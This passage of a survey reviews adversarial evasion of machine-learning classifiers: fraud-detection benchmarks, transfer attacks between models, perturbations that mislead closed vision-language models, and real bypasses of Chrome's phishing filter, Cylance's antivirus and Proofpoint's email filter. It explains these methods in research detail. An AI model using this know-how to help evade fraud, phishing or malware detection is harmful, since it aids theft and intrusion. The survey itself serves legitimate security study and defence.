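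Each test set was a fifth of a 10 per cent sample, so 2,832.3 flips amount to about 11 per cent of some 26,800 loans. A flip is any change of label, including a good loan relabelled as bad, which no borrower would want. The CCFD test set contained only about ten frauds, so its results varied widely from run to run.

### Tree models and defences in FraudBench

Gradient attacks don't work on XGBoost, so Zeng and colleagues compared the three kinds of model with Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. The ranking depended on whether they counted invalid records. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network did best with invalid records included (0.109, against 0.037 for XGBoost), but XGBoost did best after they were filtered out (0.548, against 0.432).

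The filtered ranking may mostly reflect how well the models perform without an attack. On the three data sets with rules, the neural network's filtered score was within 0.003 of its score on unaltered data. Square Attack never repaired records during the search, so FraudBench doesn't show how XGBoost alone would perform against an attacker who follows the rules.

On CCFD, HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, cut the area under the curve for XGBoost, a tree-based model, to 0.002, while Square Attack left it at 0.774. Part of that gap may come from larger changes to the inputs, because HopSkipJump in its usual form has no fixed limit on their size.

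The next table compares defences, using repairs and the mask for data sets that have rules. Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the mean with the value at that limit.

| Data set | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
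| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training was the best defence on all three data sets with rules. On Lending Club it restored the area under the curve to the level of an undefended model not under attack. But the training used the same attack and size limit as the test, so a different attack might be more effective. Clipping probably failed because the perturbations were too small to reach the clipping limit, and because it removed extreme values found in some genuine frauds. The ensemble did well only on CCFD, whose test set had about ten frauds.

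FraudBench also doesn't measure what an attack costs or earns. The attacker could move each number by up to a tenth of its standard deviation, whether that meant giving up 1 euro or 1,000. The same limit effectively ruled out changing a category, because an entry of 1 could fall only to 0.9 and an entry of 0 could rise only to 0.1, so the repair step always restored the original category. Real fraudsters can switch to another product or card brand.

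### Rules learned from the data

The instalment formula is public knowledge, but a tester may have to extract other rules from the data, as the attack system *CaFA* does. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested such rules on bank marketing records. About 88 per cent of genuine records obeyed all 5,000 rules they chose, and the rules detected 75 per cent of the records they had deliberately made invalid. The type of rule that Sheatsley and colleagues had used detected only 8 per cent. A high "feasible" success rate under that type of rule is therefore weak evidence that the attack's records could exist.

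Extracted rules can also be too strict. One reference rule for the marketing data requires students to be single and no older than 35. The rule held for 99.8 per cent of the records, but a married student of 40 is possible, and a fraudster could pose as one.

On average, *CaFA* had to change 15 to 30 per cent of the features. Ben-Tov and colleagues also used it to guide changes they made by hand to 11 real phishing pages, and got up to about 55 per cent of them past their own detector. On these pages, the extracted rules gave no advantage over changing as few features as possible, because they missed subtle relations between different kinds of link. None of the study's data sets concerned payment fraud, so the study is better evidence for the method than for how vulnerable banks are.

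### Anonymised features

The bank behind the CCFD data protected its customers by replacing most of the original features with 28 mixtures of them, called principal components. Only the time and amount remain readable. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the fast gradient sign method to attack a logistic regression model trained on these data. Recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56, while accuracy stayed at 0.99.

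The attack changed every feature by 2.2 in that feature's own units. In the paper's example, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time shifted by 2.2 seconds, which a thief could easily arrange. But the attack also changed all 28 components by 2.2, one of them from about −0.002 to −2.202. Nobody outside the bank knows which payment, if any, would produce those values, so the result is weak evidence of what a thief could do.

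Recall also stopped falling once the step exceeded 2.2. A linear model's score keeps falling as the step grows, so Fok and colleagues' suggestion that larger changes may carry frauds too far from their original distribution can't explain the plateau. A fault in the attack is more likely. For example, the computer may have rounded the gradient to zero for the frauds to which the model gave the highest fraud scores, so the attack never changed them. If so, worst-case recall is below 0.56.

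The researchers then tried the 36 altered frauds that had fooled the logistic regression on a random forest, and 34 of them (94 per cent) fooled it too. The attack clearly transferred between very different kinds of model, but the changes were large and both models learned from the same data, which included artificial frauds generated by blending real ones. A thief would have to build the surrogate from other data.

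### A bank's overdraft model

For *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues had access to a model in use at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. The model accepts or rejects customers' requests to overdraw an account. It is a random forest of 500 trees that uses 46 features, and it had processed more than 400,000 requests over 30 months. The bank approves the requests that the model accepts and sends the rest to an employee, who can overrule the model.

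An existing attack on decision trees changed the model's decision in 75 per cent of cases, but every altered record broke a rule of the data. The researchers then built an evolutionary search that could change only the 16 features a customer can influence. It rated candidate records by whether they fooled the model, obeyed the rules, stayed close to the original and obtained a large overdraft. The search succeeded for 8.45 per cent of the real requests and produced about 13,000 valid records.

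Ghamizi and colleagues' attack on a bank's model succeeded 8.45 per cent of the time. That rate is lower than most in the research literature, but it is better evidence because the model, the rules and the limits on the attacker all came from the bank, and no person checks an accepted request. Dyrmishi and colleagues found only five studies on finance among the 53 they reviewed, and single out this one for measuring success by the money the bank would lose. When Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the model on the records the attack had altered, the same search no longer succeeded under similar conditions. They worked on a laboratory copy of the problem, so the result doesn't show that any customer had tried the attack.

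### Attackers with a spending goal

Most of these attacks alter one record at a time, but a thief usually wants to take a certain sum. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, describe a theft by its total amount, number of payments and duration. A thief who steals 10,000 euros in 24 payments over a day, for instance, takes about 417 euros an hour.

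Each payment changes the features of the next. If the victim made ten payments in the past month, averaging 50 euros, one theft of 417 euros raises the average to 83 euros, and a second of the same size raises it to 111. The thief can't set the average directly, which is another example of the gap between feature space and problem space. A defender who wants to train on perturbed payments has the same problem. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, 2023) proposes adversarial training that carries each change in a payment through to the totals and averages.

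Carminati and colleagues avoid the problem by generating ordinary payments. The attacker first trains a surrogate fraud model, then computes the features that each candidate payment would have, given the victim's history. The attacker discards candidates that the surrogate flags and makes the others. The researchers tested four levels of knowledge:

- full knowledge of the bank's system
- knowledge of how the bank computes its features
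- possession of the bank's training data, but no knowledge of its model
- no knowledge of the system, and only old data or data from another bank

The researchers took about a million real transfers from a banking group and added artificial frauds designed with experts. Between 60 and 100 per cent of the attacks evaded detection, depending mainly on the detector. Knowing more about the system made little difference unless the attacker knew everything. This suggests that keeping the model secret gives banks limited protection.

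Even the least knowledgeable attacker needs about a month of the victim's transactions. An attacker could get these through malware on the victim's device or stolen login details, but someone who has only copied a card wouldn't have them. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) had earlier shown, on data from a large Italian bank, that a well-equipped attacker could disguise frauds as normal behaviour.

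*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the thief can see the victim's history. It divides the features into those the thief controls, those the thief knows but can't change, and those the thief doesn't know. The thief can't test the system without risk, because every attempt is a real payment and a refusal may get the card blocked. But the payments don't have to look normal to a person, because investigators see only the few that the system flags.

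The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each stolen card, the program draws values for the features it controls from a probability distribution and submits the payment. The reward is 1 if the payment is accepted and 0 if it is refused. The program then shifts the distribution towards values that worked. The table shows the share of payments accepted in tests on simulated data, compared with an imitation attack that copies the statistics of genuine payments and doesn't learn from refusals.

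| What the thief controls | Model | First 300 payments | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| All features | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Payment only, histories unknown | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Payment only, histories unknown | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

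The two models missed similar shares of ordinary fraud, 18 and 19 per cent, but differed greatly under attack. When the thief didn't know the histories of the customer and the payment terminal, the forest accepted 28 per cent of the thief's payments, not much more than the share of ordinary fraud it missed. At that rate, about 2,900 of 4,000 attempts would fail, and the thief could lose a card each time.

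The forest did worse on the anonymised CCFD payments. With three quarters of the features outside the thief's control, it accepted 64 to 69 per cent of the first 4,000 payments, and the neural network accepted 96 per cent. But Lunghi and colleagues had to choose at random which features the thief controlled, because they couldn't tell from the anonymised data which ones a thief could set. They also trained and tested on data that were half fraudulent, and their only rule outside the model rejected payments with extreme values. The simulated results are easier to interpret, and they suggest that account history protects a tree-based model better than it protects a neural network.

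### What public data sets leave out

CCFD covers only two days in September 2013, and FraudBench treats each record as separate. A bank can look at the whole sequence of attempts, including the refused ones. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) examines 2,880 payment histories in which people had marked signs of fraud. In a group in which most histories showed evasion, the median time between a setback and the next attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours elsewhere. In one history, a refused customer tried a new card on the same device, then changed both card and device but kept the same internet address. A model that processes one row at a time could miss the connection between these attempts. The thousands of attempts that *FRAUD-RLA* requires would leave similar traces unless the thief spread them over many devices and addresses.

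An attacker can also exploit an account's history. *TRIDENT-Seq* describes "account warming", in which a fraudster builds up ordinary-looking activity before misusing an account. A mask that freezes every history feature excludes this tactic, so tests that use it understate what a patient fraudster who owns the account can do.

Public data sets give the correct label with every record, whereas a bank may wait weeks for it. BGL BNP Paribas learns that an approved overdraft was a mistake only when the customer fails to repay on time. For a rejected request, it has to estimate from later transactions whether the customer would have repaid. An attack can therefore work for some time before the bank has the examples it needs to retrain. Simonetto's doctoral thesis, which draws on the same bank's experience, studies retraining with realistic delays in labelling and deployment. When a bank does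 update its model, a method that took the attacker hundreds of cards to learn may stop working. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) notes that most attacks were developed against static systems, although many real applications process a continuous stream of data.

Banks also apply rules that don't appear in these data sets, such as spending limits, blocks on stolen cards and confirmation by text message. Some, like the identity checks that fraudsters have defeated with altered video, apply before the first payment. A perturbed payment that the model accepts may still break one of these rules. A thief who can get round the rules may not need to perturb a payment that the model would have accepted anyway.

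## Experiments on transfer from one model to another

An attacker who can't test inputs on the target model without being noticed or refused can test them on a surrogate model instead. The target's operator can't see these tests, so limiting queries doesn't prevent them. The attack works only if the two models make similar mistakes, and success rates in experiments have ranged from almost zero to more than 90 per cent.

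### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how similar the models have to be. Suppose the attacker can change an input x by a total of ε, measured by the norm ‖δ‖₂. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss at x. Close to x the loss is roughly linear, so a change δ raises it by

ΔL ≈ δ · g

where the dot means multiplying each entry of δ by the matching entry of g and adding up the results. The best change of length ε points along g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. An attacker who has only a surrogate, with gradient ĝ, moves along that gradient instead:

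δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂

The target's loss then rises by

ΔL ≈ ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Dividing by the best possible increase leaves

R = cos θ = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖₂ ‖g‖₂)

If R is 1, the surrogate is as useful as the target. If R is 0, the attack has no effect, and if R is negative, the attack pushes the target towards the right answer.

A linear model makes a cosine of 0.3 easy to picture because the gradient of its score is its list of weights. The fraud model described earlier has 1,000 features, each weighted +0.01 or −0.01, and gives the payment log-odds of +0.8. The surrogate's weights are the same size but have the right sign for only 650 features, so the cosine is (650 − 350) / 1,000 = 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees. An attacker who knew the real weights could lower the score by 1.0 by moving every feature by 0.1. With the surrogate's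 weights, the same change lowers the score on 650 features but raises it on 350, so the total falls by only 0.3, to +0.5, which is still a 62 per cent probability of fraud. To bring that down to 50 per cent, the attacker would have to move each feature by about 0.27, compared with 0.08 using the real weights. The attack with 0.1 changes fails even though the surrogate's cosine is about ten times the 0.03 that random signs would typically give.

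The formula changes slightly for other norms, and it becomes less accurate if the target's loss curves sharply. The cosine is only a relative measure, so even a perfectly aligned surrogate achieves little if the target's gradient is short. An attacker can't calculate the cosine without the target's gradient, but an operator can calculate it for any surrogate an attacker might plausibly use.

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten 8s and 9s, training targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images. The better aligned two models were, the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Surrogates trained with a penalty on complexity generally worked best, because they varied less from one training sample to another. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it.

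How well attacks transferred to random forests depended on what the attacker could change. One tree in the digit experiment tested whether a pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack reversed the result by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because the attack changed almost every pixel, it was likely to cross some threshold on every path through a tree. In the Android malware experiment, the attacker could only add features, and at most 30 out of 5,000. Such an attack seldom affects all the trees, and the forests were much more robust. The 94 per cent transfer to a random forest in Fok and colleagues' fraud experiment is therefore less alarming, since their attack changed every feature.

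In all these experiments, the attacker knew which features the target used. That assumption is reasonable for images, where the features are the pixels, but a phisher or card thief would have to guess many of the features.

### Commercial image services

Two groups shaped the early research on attacking commercial services. Papernot and colleagues (2017) queried the target and used its answers to prepare the attack. Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked several surrogates by averaging their predicted probabilities, and also tested transfer against a cloud service. They found that untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, transferred easily. Targeted attacks, which aim for one wrong label, almost never transferred with existing methods, but a large proportion did when made on several surrogates together. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*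 (2020) reported success rates above 90 per cent against services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with two queries per image.

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) found much lower rates in the most systematic study, *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They attacked image services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu with 180 combinations of surrogate model, training method and attack. They used 200 images for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying people's gender.

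Success was hard to define because a service could return several correct labels for one image. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "sports" with 91.7 per cent confidence, "sphere" with 86.7 and "baseball" with 78.9. Mao and colleagues therefore listed acceptable labels for each object and ignored any label with confidence below 50 per cent for Google and Amazon, or 10 per cent for Alibaba and Baidu. They counted an attack as successful if no acceptable label remained.

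On the object task, attacks made on one common family of surrogates succeeded on average 23.2 per cent of the time against Google, 19.3 per cent against Baidu, 7.1 per cent against Amazon and 6.4 per cent against Alibaba. An attacker who chose a method at random could expect these rates, so a skilled attacker should do better. Mao and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank the companies, because the results depend on the chosen objects, labels and thresholds.

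Several rules of thumb from laboratory work did not hold for the cloud services:

- **Simpler surrogates are better.** A 16-layer version of one network did about 8 percentage points better than versions with 11, 13 or 19 layers. In another family, depth made no difference on the object task.
- **One family of networks, VGG, makes the best surrogates.** No family was consistently best.
- **An attack transfers better if the surrogate's raw score for the wrong label is far ahead of the next.** This did not hold for Amazon or Alibaba. The gap between the surrogate's probabilities was a better guide.
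- **Targeted attacks made on a single surrogate almost never transfer.** The services returned the surrogate's wrong label for between 2.9 and 10.0 per cent of images, sometimes alongside the correct one.

The result on simple surrogates contradicts Demontis and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because they measured complexity by how much a model's loss varied, whereas Mao and colleagues counted layers. The most complex surrogate in the earlier study was a two-layer network, and Mao and colleagues found that such a network was right only about 15 per cent of the time on their object task, too rarely to be a useful surrogate.

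The one-step fast gradient sign method did consistently transfer better than projected gradient descent, probably because many small steps fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate model. A benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, suggests that this applies only to basic versions of the attacks. They made perturbations on a ResNet-50 network and tested them on other networks. Against one VGG network, the one-step attack succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time and a plain multi-step attack 36.5 per cent. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, raised the multi-step rate to 57.9 per cent, and several newer versions exceeded 80 per cent.

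Mao and colleagues also found that the total size of a change (‖δ‖₂) predicted success against the services much better than the largest change to any one pixel value. To test this, they generated random noise that moved every value up or down by 0.1, repeating until it fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. Although the noise used no gradients, the services misclassified between 16.5 and 39.1 per cent of these images, more than with many of the calculated attacks. Some of what the study counts as transfer may therefore result from noise degrading the image rather than from a weakness that the surrogate and target share.

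### Shared pretraining and data in medical models

Developers of medical classifiers often start from a network already trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, a practice called pretraining. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested whether this shared starting point helps attackers. They trained two kinds of network to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, signs of disease in chest X-rays and cancer in lymph node slides. They then varied what the surrogate and target had in common. The table shows the target's AUC, averaged over the two kinds of network and two attacks. A lower AUC means the attack did more damage.

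| Pretraining | Architecture | Training data | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target pretrained | No attack | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained | Same | Same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained | Different | Same | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target not pretrained | No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pretrained | Same | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neither pretrained | Same | Different | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
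| Neither pretrained | Different | Same | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Neither pretrained | Different | Different | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

An AUC of 0.00 means that the retinal model scored practically every diseased eye as less likely to be diseased than every healthy one. The attacker altered images of both diseased and healthy eyes to get this result, which a fraudster falsifying a few claims would have no reason to do.

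Pretraining helped the attacker most on the task where it improved accuracy most. On lymph node slides, pretraining did not improve accuracy, and attacks transferred better between networks that had not been pretrained. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks which benefit from pretraining keep more of what they learned from photographs, and so have more similar decision boundaries. When only the target was pretrained, the retinal model still had an AUC of 0.80 under attack, even though the attacker's network used the same architecture and data.

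Training the surrogate and target models on different data weakened most of the attacks, even though the two sets were random halves of one collection. A real attacker's images would probably come from another hospital and differ more. According to Bortsova and colleagues, earlier studies of surrogate attacks on medical models, including Finlayson and colleagues' study, trained both models on the same data. Their success rates therefore apply to an outsider with unusual access to the target's training data.

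Attacks can still transfer to a model trained on private data. Bortsova and colleagues trained some retinal target models on about 3,900 images to imitate a hospital with a small collection. An attack built on a surrogate with the same architecture, but trained on images from other patients, reduced a pretrained target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. The AUC of a target without pretraining barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.60, but a model that poor has little clinical value.

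When the researchers shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels, AUC fell by at most 0.01, so ordinary noise doesn't explain these results. Because perturbations made without access to the target model became visible before they reached their full effect, the researchers also question Ma and colleagues' view that medical images are especially easy to attack.

### Closed vision-language models

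Attackers have no access to the gradients or parameters of commercial vision-language models. But these models use encoders, networks that turn a picture into numerical features, and their encoders may share weaknesses with public ones. An attacker can perturb a picture until several public encoders give it nearly the same features as an unrelated picture. If the attack transfers, the commercial model describes the unrelated picture when it is given the perturbed one.

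*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack of this kind, IAU-FOA, and compares it with older ones on 1,000 pairs of pictures. IAU-FOA matches features of small regions and of the whole picture, and varies brightness and colour during the calculation so that the result depends less on any one encoder. The attacks in the table all used the same five surrogates and changed no pixel value by more than 16 on the 255-point scale. The target model described both pictures, and GPT-4o rated how similar the descriptions were. A rating of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success.

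| Attack | Six open models | Six commercial models | Five newer commercial models (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 1.2% | 0.6% | – |
| M-Attack | 59.2% | 34.8% | – |
| M-Attack-v2 | 74.7% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| MPCAttack | 78.5% | 58.9% | 45.2% |
| IAU-FOA | 86.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |

Among the newer models, IAU-FOA's success rate was 55.7 per cent against GPT-5.6-Luna, 75.6 per cent against Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 per cent against Gemini 3.7 Flash. The success of these targeted attacks fits Liu and colleagues' finding that such attacks can transfer when made on several surrogate models. The near-zero rate for AnyAttack suggests that GPT-4o rarely rated unrelated descriptions as similar.

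All the attacks did worse on commercial models than on open ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found that direct transfer was less effective against commercial models, and attributed this to a larger gap between surrogate and target. Newer models are not always harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models were more robust than small GPT-4.1 models, but IAU-FOA did slightly better against Gemini 3.7 Flash than against Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6 per cent).

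Jia and colleagues' results show that an outsider can control much of what these models report about a picture, but not how often a wrong description would change the decision of a system built on them. An insurer or a phishing filter would prompt the model with a narrower question, and could also give it the patient's record or the web address.

### Compression, filters and detection

Websites often compress or resize an uploaded image before a model receives it. Jia and colleagues tested whether their perturbations still work after such processing, using 100 pairs of pictures and six commercial models. JPEG compression at a common quality setting lowered IAU-FOA's success rate from 85.5 to 80.3 per cent. A filter that replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5 per cent. DISCO, a network trained to remove perturbations, lowered it to 58.7 per cent.

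Compression was much more effective in *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered pictures of cats so that their own image classifier would label them as dogs. All four of their attacks queried this classifier for its confidence scores, and only one, ECLIPSE, also used a surrogate, to find which parts of the picture mattered. They counted an altered picture as surviving compression if the classifier's confidence that it showed a dog fell by less than 0.05. They also trained a separate classifier to spot altered pictures from their patterns of fine and coarse detail.

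| Attack | Survived JPEG compression | AUC of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, so the coarser patterns of ECLIPSE and Square Attack survived it more often. The detector easily identified Square Attack's pattern but did no better than guessing on ECLIPSE's.

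The two studies' results probably differ so much because their attacks stop at different points. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the classifier's confidence in the wrong label passes 0.5, so a slight drop in that confidence can undo the attack. Jia and colleagues' attack runs for 300 steps regardless of how high that confidence already is. Demontis and colleagues similarly recommend that attacks meant to transfer push an input as far past the decision boundary as the perturbation limit allows.

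### What raises and lowers transfer

| Condition | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several surrogates | Raises transfer | Success against one vision transformer rose from 14.5% to 32.2% (Wang, Ge and colleagues) |
| Shared pretraining | Usually raises it | AUC under attack was 0.31 with it and 0.48 without it for chest X-rays, but the reverse held for lymph node slides (Bortsova and colleagues) |
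| Larger changes | Usually raise it | Retinal AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.34 when the limit was six times as large (Bortsova and colleagues) |
| Different preprocessing | Lowers it | A median filter cut MPCAttack's success from 69.0% to 38.2% (Jia and colleagues) |
| One particular wrong label | Lowers it | An attack on several surrogates got any wrong label from another transformer 65.3% of the time, but the chosen one only 0.9% (Wang, Ge and colleagues) |
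| Limits on what the attacker can change | Lower it | Random forests were much more robust when the attacker could only add a few features (Demontis and colleagues) |

Transfer is harder when the attacker needs a particular label from a service with hundreds of labels. Phishing and fraud detectors usually have only two labels, so any error on a harmful input is the one the attacker wants. Limits on the attacker matter more in those fields and in malware detection, where researchers have tested transfer attacks against Gmail's file router and the antivirus product BitDefender.

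### Why the rates can't be ranked

The title of the 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack, as listed in the references of *SGHA-Attack* (2026), gives a success rate of over 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, the same method succeeded 34.8 per cent of the time. Both figures could be correct, because the target models were different, and the two papers may also have used different surrogates and tests of success.

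Definitions of success vary widely. *On Success and Simplicity* tests whether the model can tell if a picture and a caption match, which is a different task from describing the picture. Wang, Ge and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success for an untargeted attack, including those the model would have got wrong without the attack. By this measure, even the weakest attacks succeeded on about 40 per cent of images against an adversarially trained network, though much of that was probably ordinary error. Most targeted attacks on the same network succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

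The studies also differ in how large a perturbation they allow. On the 255-point scale, Bortsova and colleagues' main experiments allowed about 2.5, Jia and colleagues 16, and Panebianco and colleagues about 25. Some researchers also test perturbed images without saving them to a file, which avoids the rounding that a real upload would involve. A target network's name is not enough to identify it either, since Wang, Ge and colleagues note that newer downloadable versions of the ResNet networks are more robust than older ones.

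The choice of test images alone can change an attack's success rate substantially. Against the same six commercial models, IAU-FOA, MPCAttack and M-Attack-v2 each scored about 10 percentage points higher on Jia and colleagues' set of 100 pairs than on the full 1,000. The three attacks ranked in the same order on both sets, so a comparison within one study can be informative even when its percentages don't apply to another.

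## Tests against products in service

Some companies install their classifier on the customer's computer, where an attacker can reverse-engineer it and doesn't need a surrogate. Google did this with the phishing filter in its Chrome browser, which had more than a billion users by 2015.

### Google's phishing filter

Chrome first compared a page's address with Google's lists of known phishing and malware sites. If the address was on neither list, the filter scored the page on the user's computer. A page that scored below 0.5 opened normally. If the score was higher, Chrome checked the page with Google's servers and blocked it if they identified it as phishing. An attacker who got the score below 0.5 therefore also avoided the servers' check.

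In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016), researchers at Renmin University of China extracted the filter from the browser. It was a logistic regression with 2,130 rules:

L = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ ∏ⱼ Vᵢⱼ

Here L is the log-odds of phishing, and the score is L converted to a probability. W₁ is a constant, Wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and the Vᵢⱼ are the values, between 0 and 1, of that rule's features. A rule has up to four features, such as the presence of a password field or a certain phrase. Because the rule multiplies these values, an attacker can reduce its contribution to zero by removing any one feature. The same feature may also belong to rules that lower the score, so removing it can raise the score instead.

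Google had stored the features as hashes, which cannot be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. Most of the features were words, phrases and parts of web addresses, so they were easy to guess from public collections of text and addresses. Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, including every feature used in 1,807 of the rules (84.8 per cent of all rules).

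The researchers then altered 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a site that tracks phishing. Adding six phrases to an imitation of Chase Bank's login page lowered its phishing score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. Pages needed an average of 3.7 added phrases, which a phisher can hide by making them the same colour as the background. All 100 altered pages opened normally in the latest version of Chrome at the time. Lowd and Meek had used much the same attack on spam filters in 2005.

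Liang and colleagues do not report a response from Google. They thought disguising the filter's code would slow attackers but not stop them, since the filter has to run on a computer the attacker controls.

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, objected that the earlier changes could spoil a page's appearance or stop it working, so they designed changes that left its screenshot identical. They tested three kinds of attacker: one who knew the rules and weights, one who knew only the rules, and one who saw only the score. All three got all 305 test pages past the filter, usually in well under a second per page. Even the third attacker had unusually good feedback, because the researchers had modified the browser's public code to print the exact score after each change.

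The 305 pages came from a collection of 3,000 phishing sites. The filter missed the other 2,695 even though their pages had not been altered, although Google's lists of known sites may have caught some of them. The 100 per cent success rate applies only to the tenth of the pages that the filter could recognise. Most of the phishers behind these sites would have gained nothing by perturbing their pages.

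Software may easily detect changes that a visitor can't see. One altered imitation of a Yahoo page contained 3,321 added links and 554 added images. Lei and colleagues proposed a check called Pelican, which compares each new page with phishing pages that the filter caught recently. It recognised all 915 altered pages in their test, three for each original. But it needs the original for comparison, so it wouldn't help against a phisher who perturbs a page before first using it.

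The same altered pages served as a transfer test against TrafficLight, a browser add-on from the security company BitDefender that has a secret design and runs partly in the cloud. TrafficLight recognised only 32 of the 305 original pages. When tested on altered versions of those 32, it recognised all of the ones made with full knowledge of Google's filter, but missed 16 of the 32 made with only the rules and 26 of the 32 (81 per cent) made with only the score.

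Lei and colleagues explain that the best-informed attacker made only small changes specific to Google's filter, while the others changed more of the page. This fits Demontis and colleagues' advice that an attack meant to transfer should go well past the surrogate's decision boundary. But the practical gain was small, since TrafficLight had already missed 273 of the original pages and the best attack raised that to 299.

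### Cylance's malware detector

Cylance's antivirus product, CylancePROTECT, relied on a neural network to recognise malware. In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a small security company, published a way to bypass it in *Cylance, I Kill You!*. They described themselves as "not AI experts".

The product's detailed log showed a score for each file, from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The researchers studied the installed software and found that the network used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on text inside the file. The model strongly favoured text from one harmless program. Adding that text to the end of a malicious file didn't change what the file did, but it raised the score of one password-stealing tool from −852 to +999.

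The researchers collected 384 malicious files from online repositories. After they added the text, in some cases several times, the model marked 88.5 per cent of the files as harmless. According to the CERT Coordination Center's note on the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the success rate in Cylance's own tests was 50 per cent. The difference matters little to an attacker who can try another file. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, judged that the attack took little effort at either rate.

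BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, disputed that this was a universal bypass. It said the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and pointed out that the product also monitored memory and controlled scripts. Skylight Cyber had partly tested this by running altered versions of well-known hacking tools on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and the product didn't stop any of them. That test is better evidence than the 88.5 per cent score alone, which is the share of the 384 files that were labelled wrongly and doesn't show how many could have infected a protected computer.

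Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July, the day the researchers published it, and began installing a patch automatically on 21 July. BlackBerry described three changes:

- The software that extracts features now looks for signs of tampering.
- The model detects when certain features have too much influence on the score.
- The model no longer uses the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had fully fixed the problem. The centre expected the patch to stop the published text from working, but thought that the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave attackers enough room to evade the detector. It based this view mainly on experience with image classifiers, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. Demetrio and colleagues later evaded two other Windows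 detectors using content from harmless programs, which suggests that the centre's concern was justified.

In September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition. The vendor had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they had no way to check.

### Proofpoint's email scores

Proofpoint's Email Protection, which organisations use to screen incoming mail, wrote its filter's scores into the headers of the emails it processed. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes how an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the filter's model on them, and use the copy to write emails that score better.

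Researchers at Silent Break Security bypassed Proofpoint's live email filter, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of a case study from a public catalogue of attacks on AI. The filter gave every word a numerical score and treated an email as spam if the total was too low, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. Early spam filters worked in a similar way, but Proofpoint's headers gave the attacker a number, while Graham-Cumming's test had shown only whether each message arrived.

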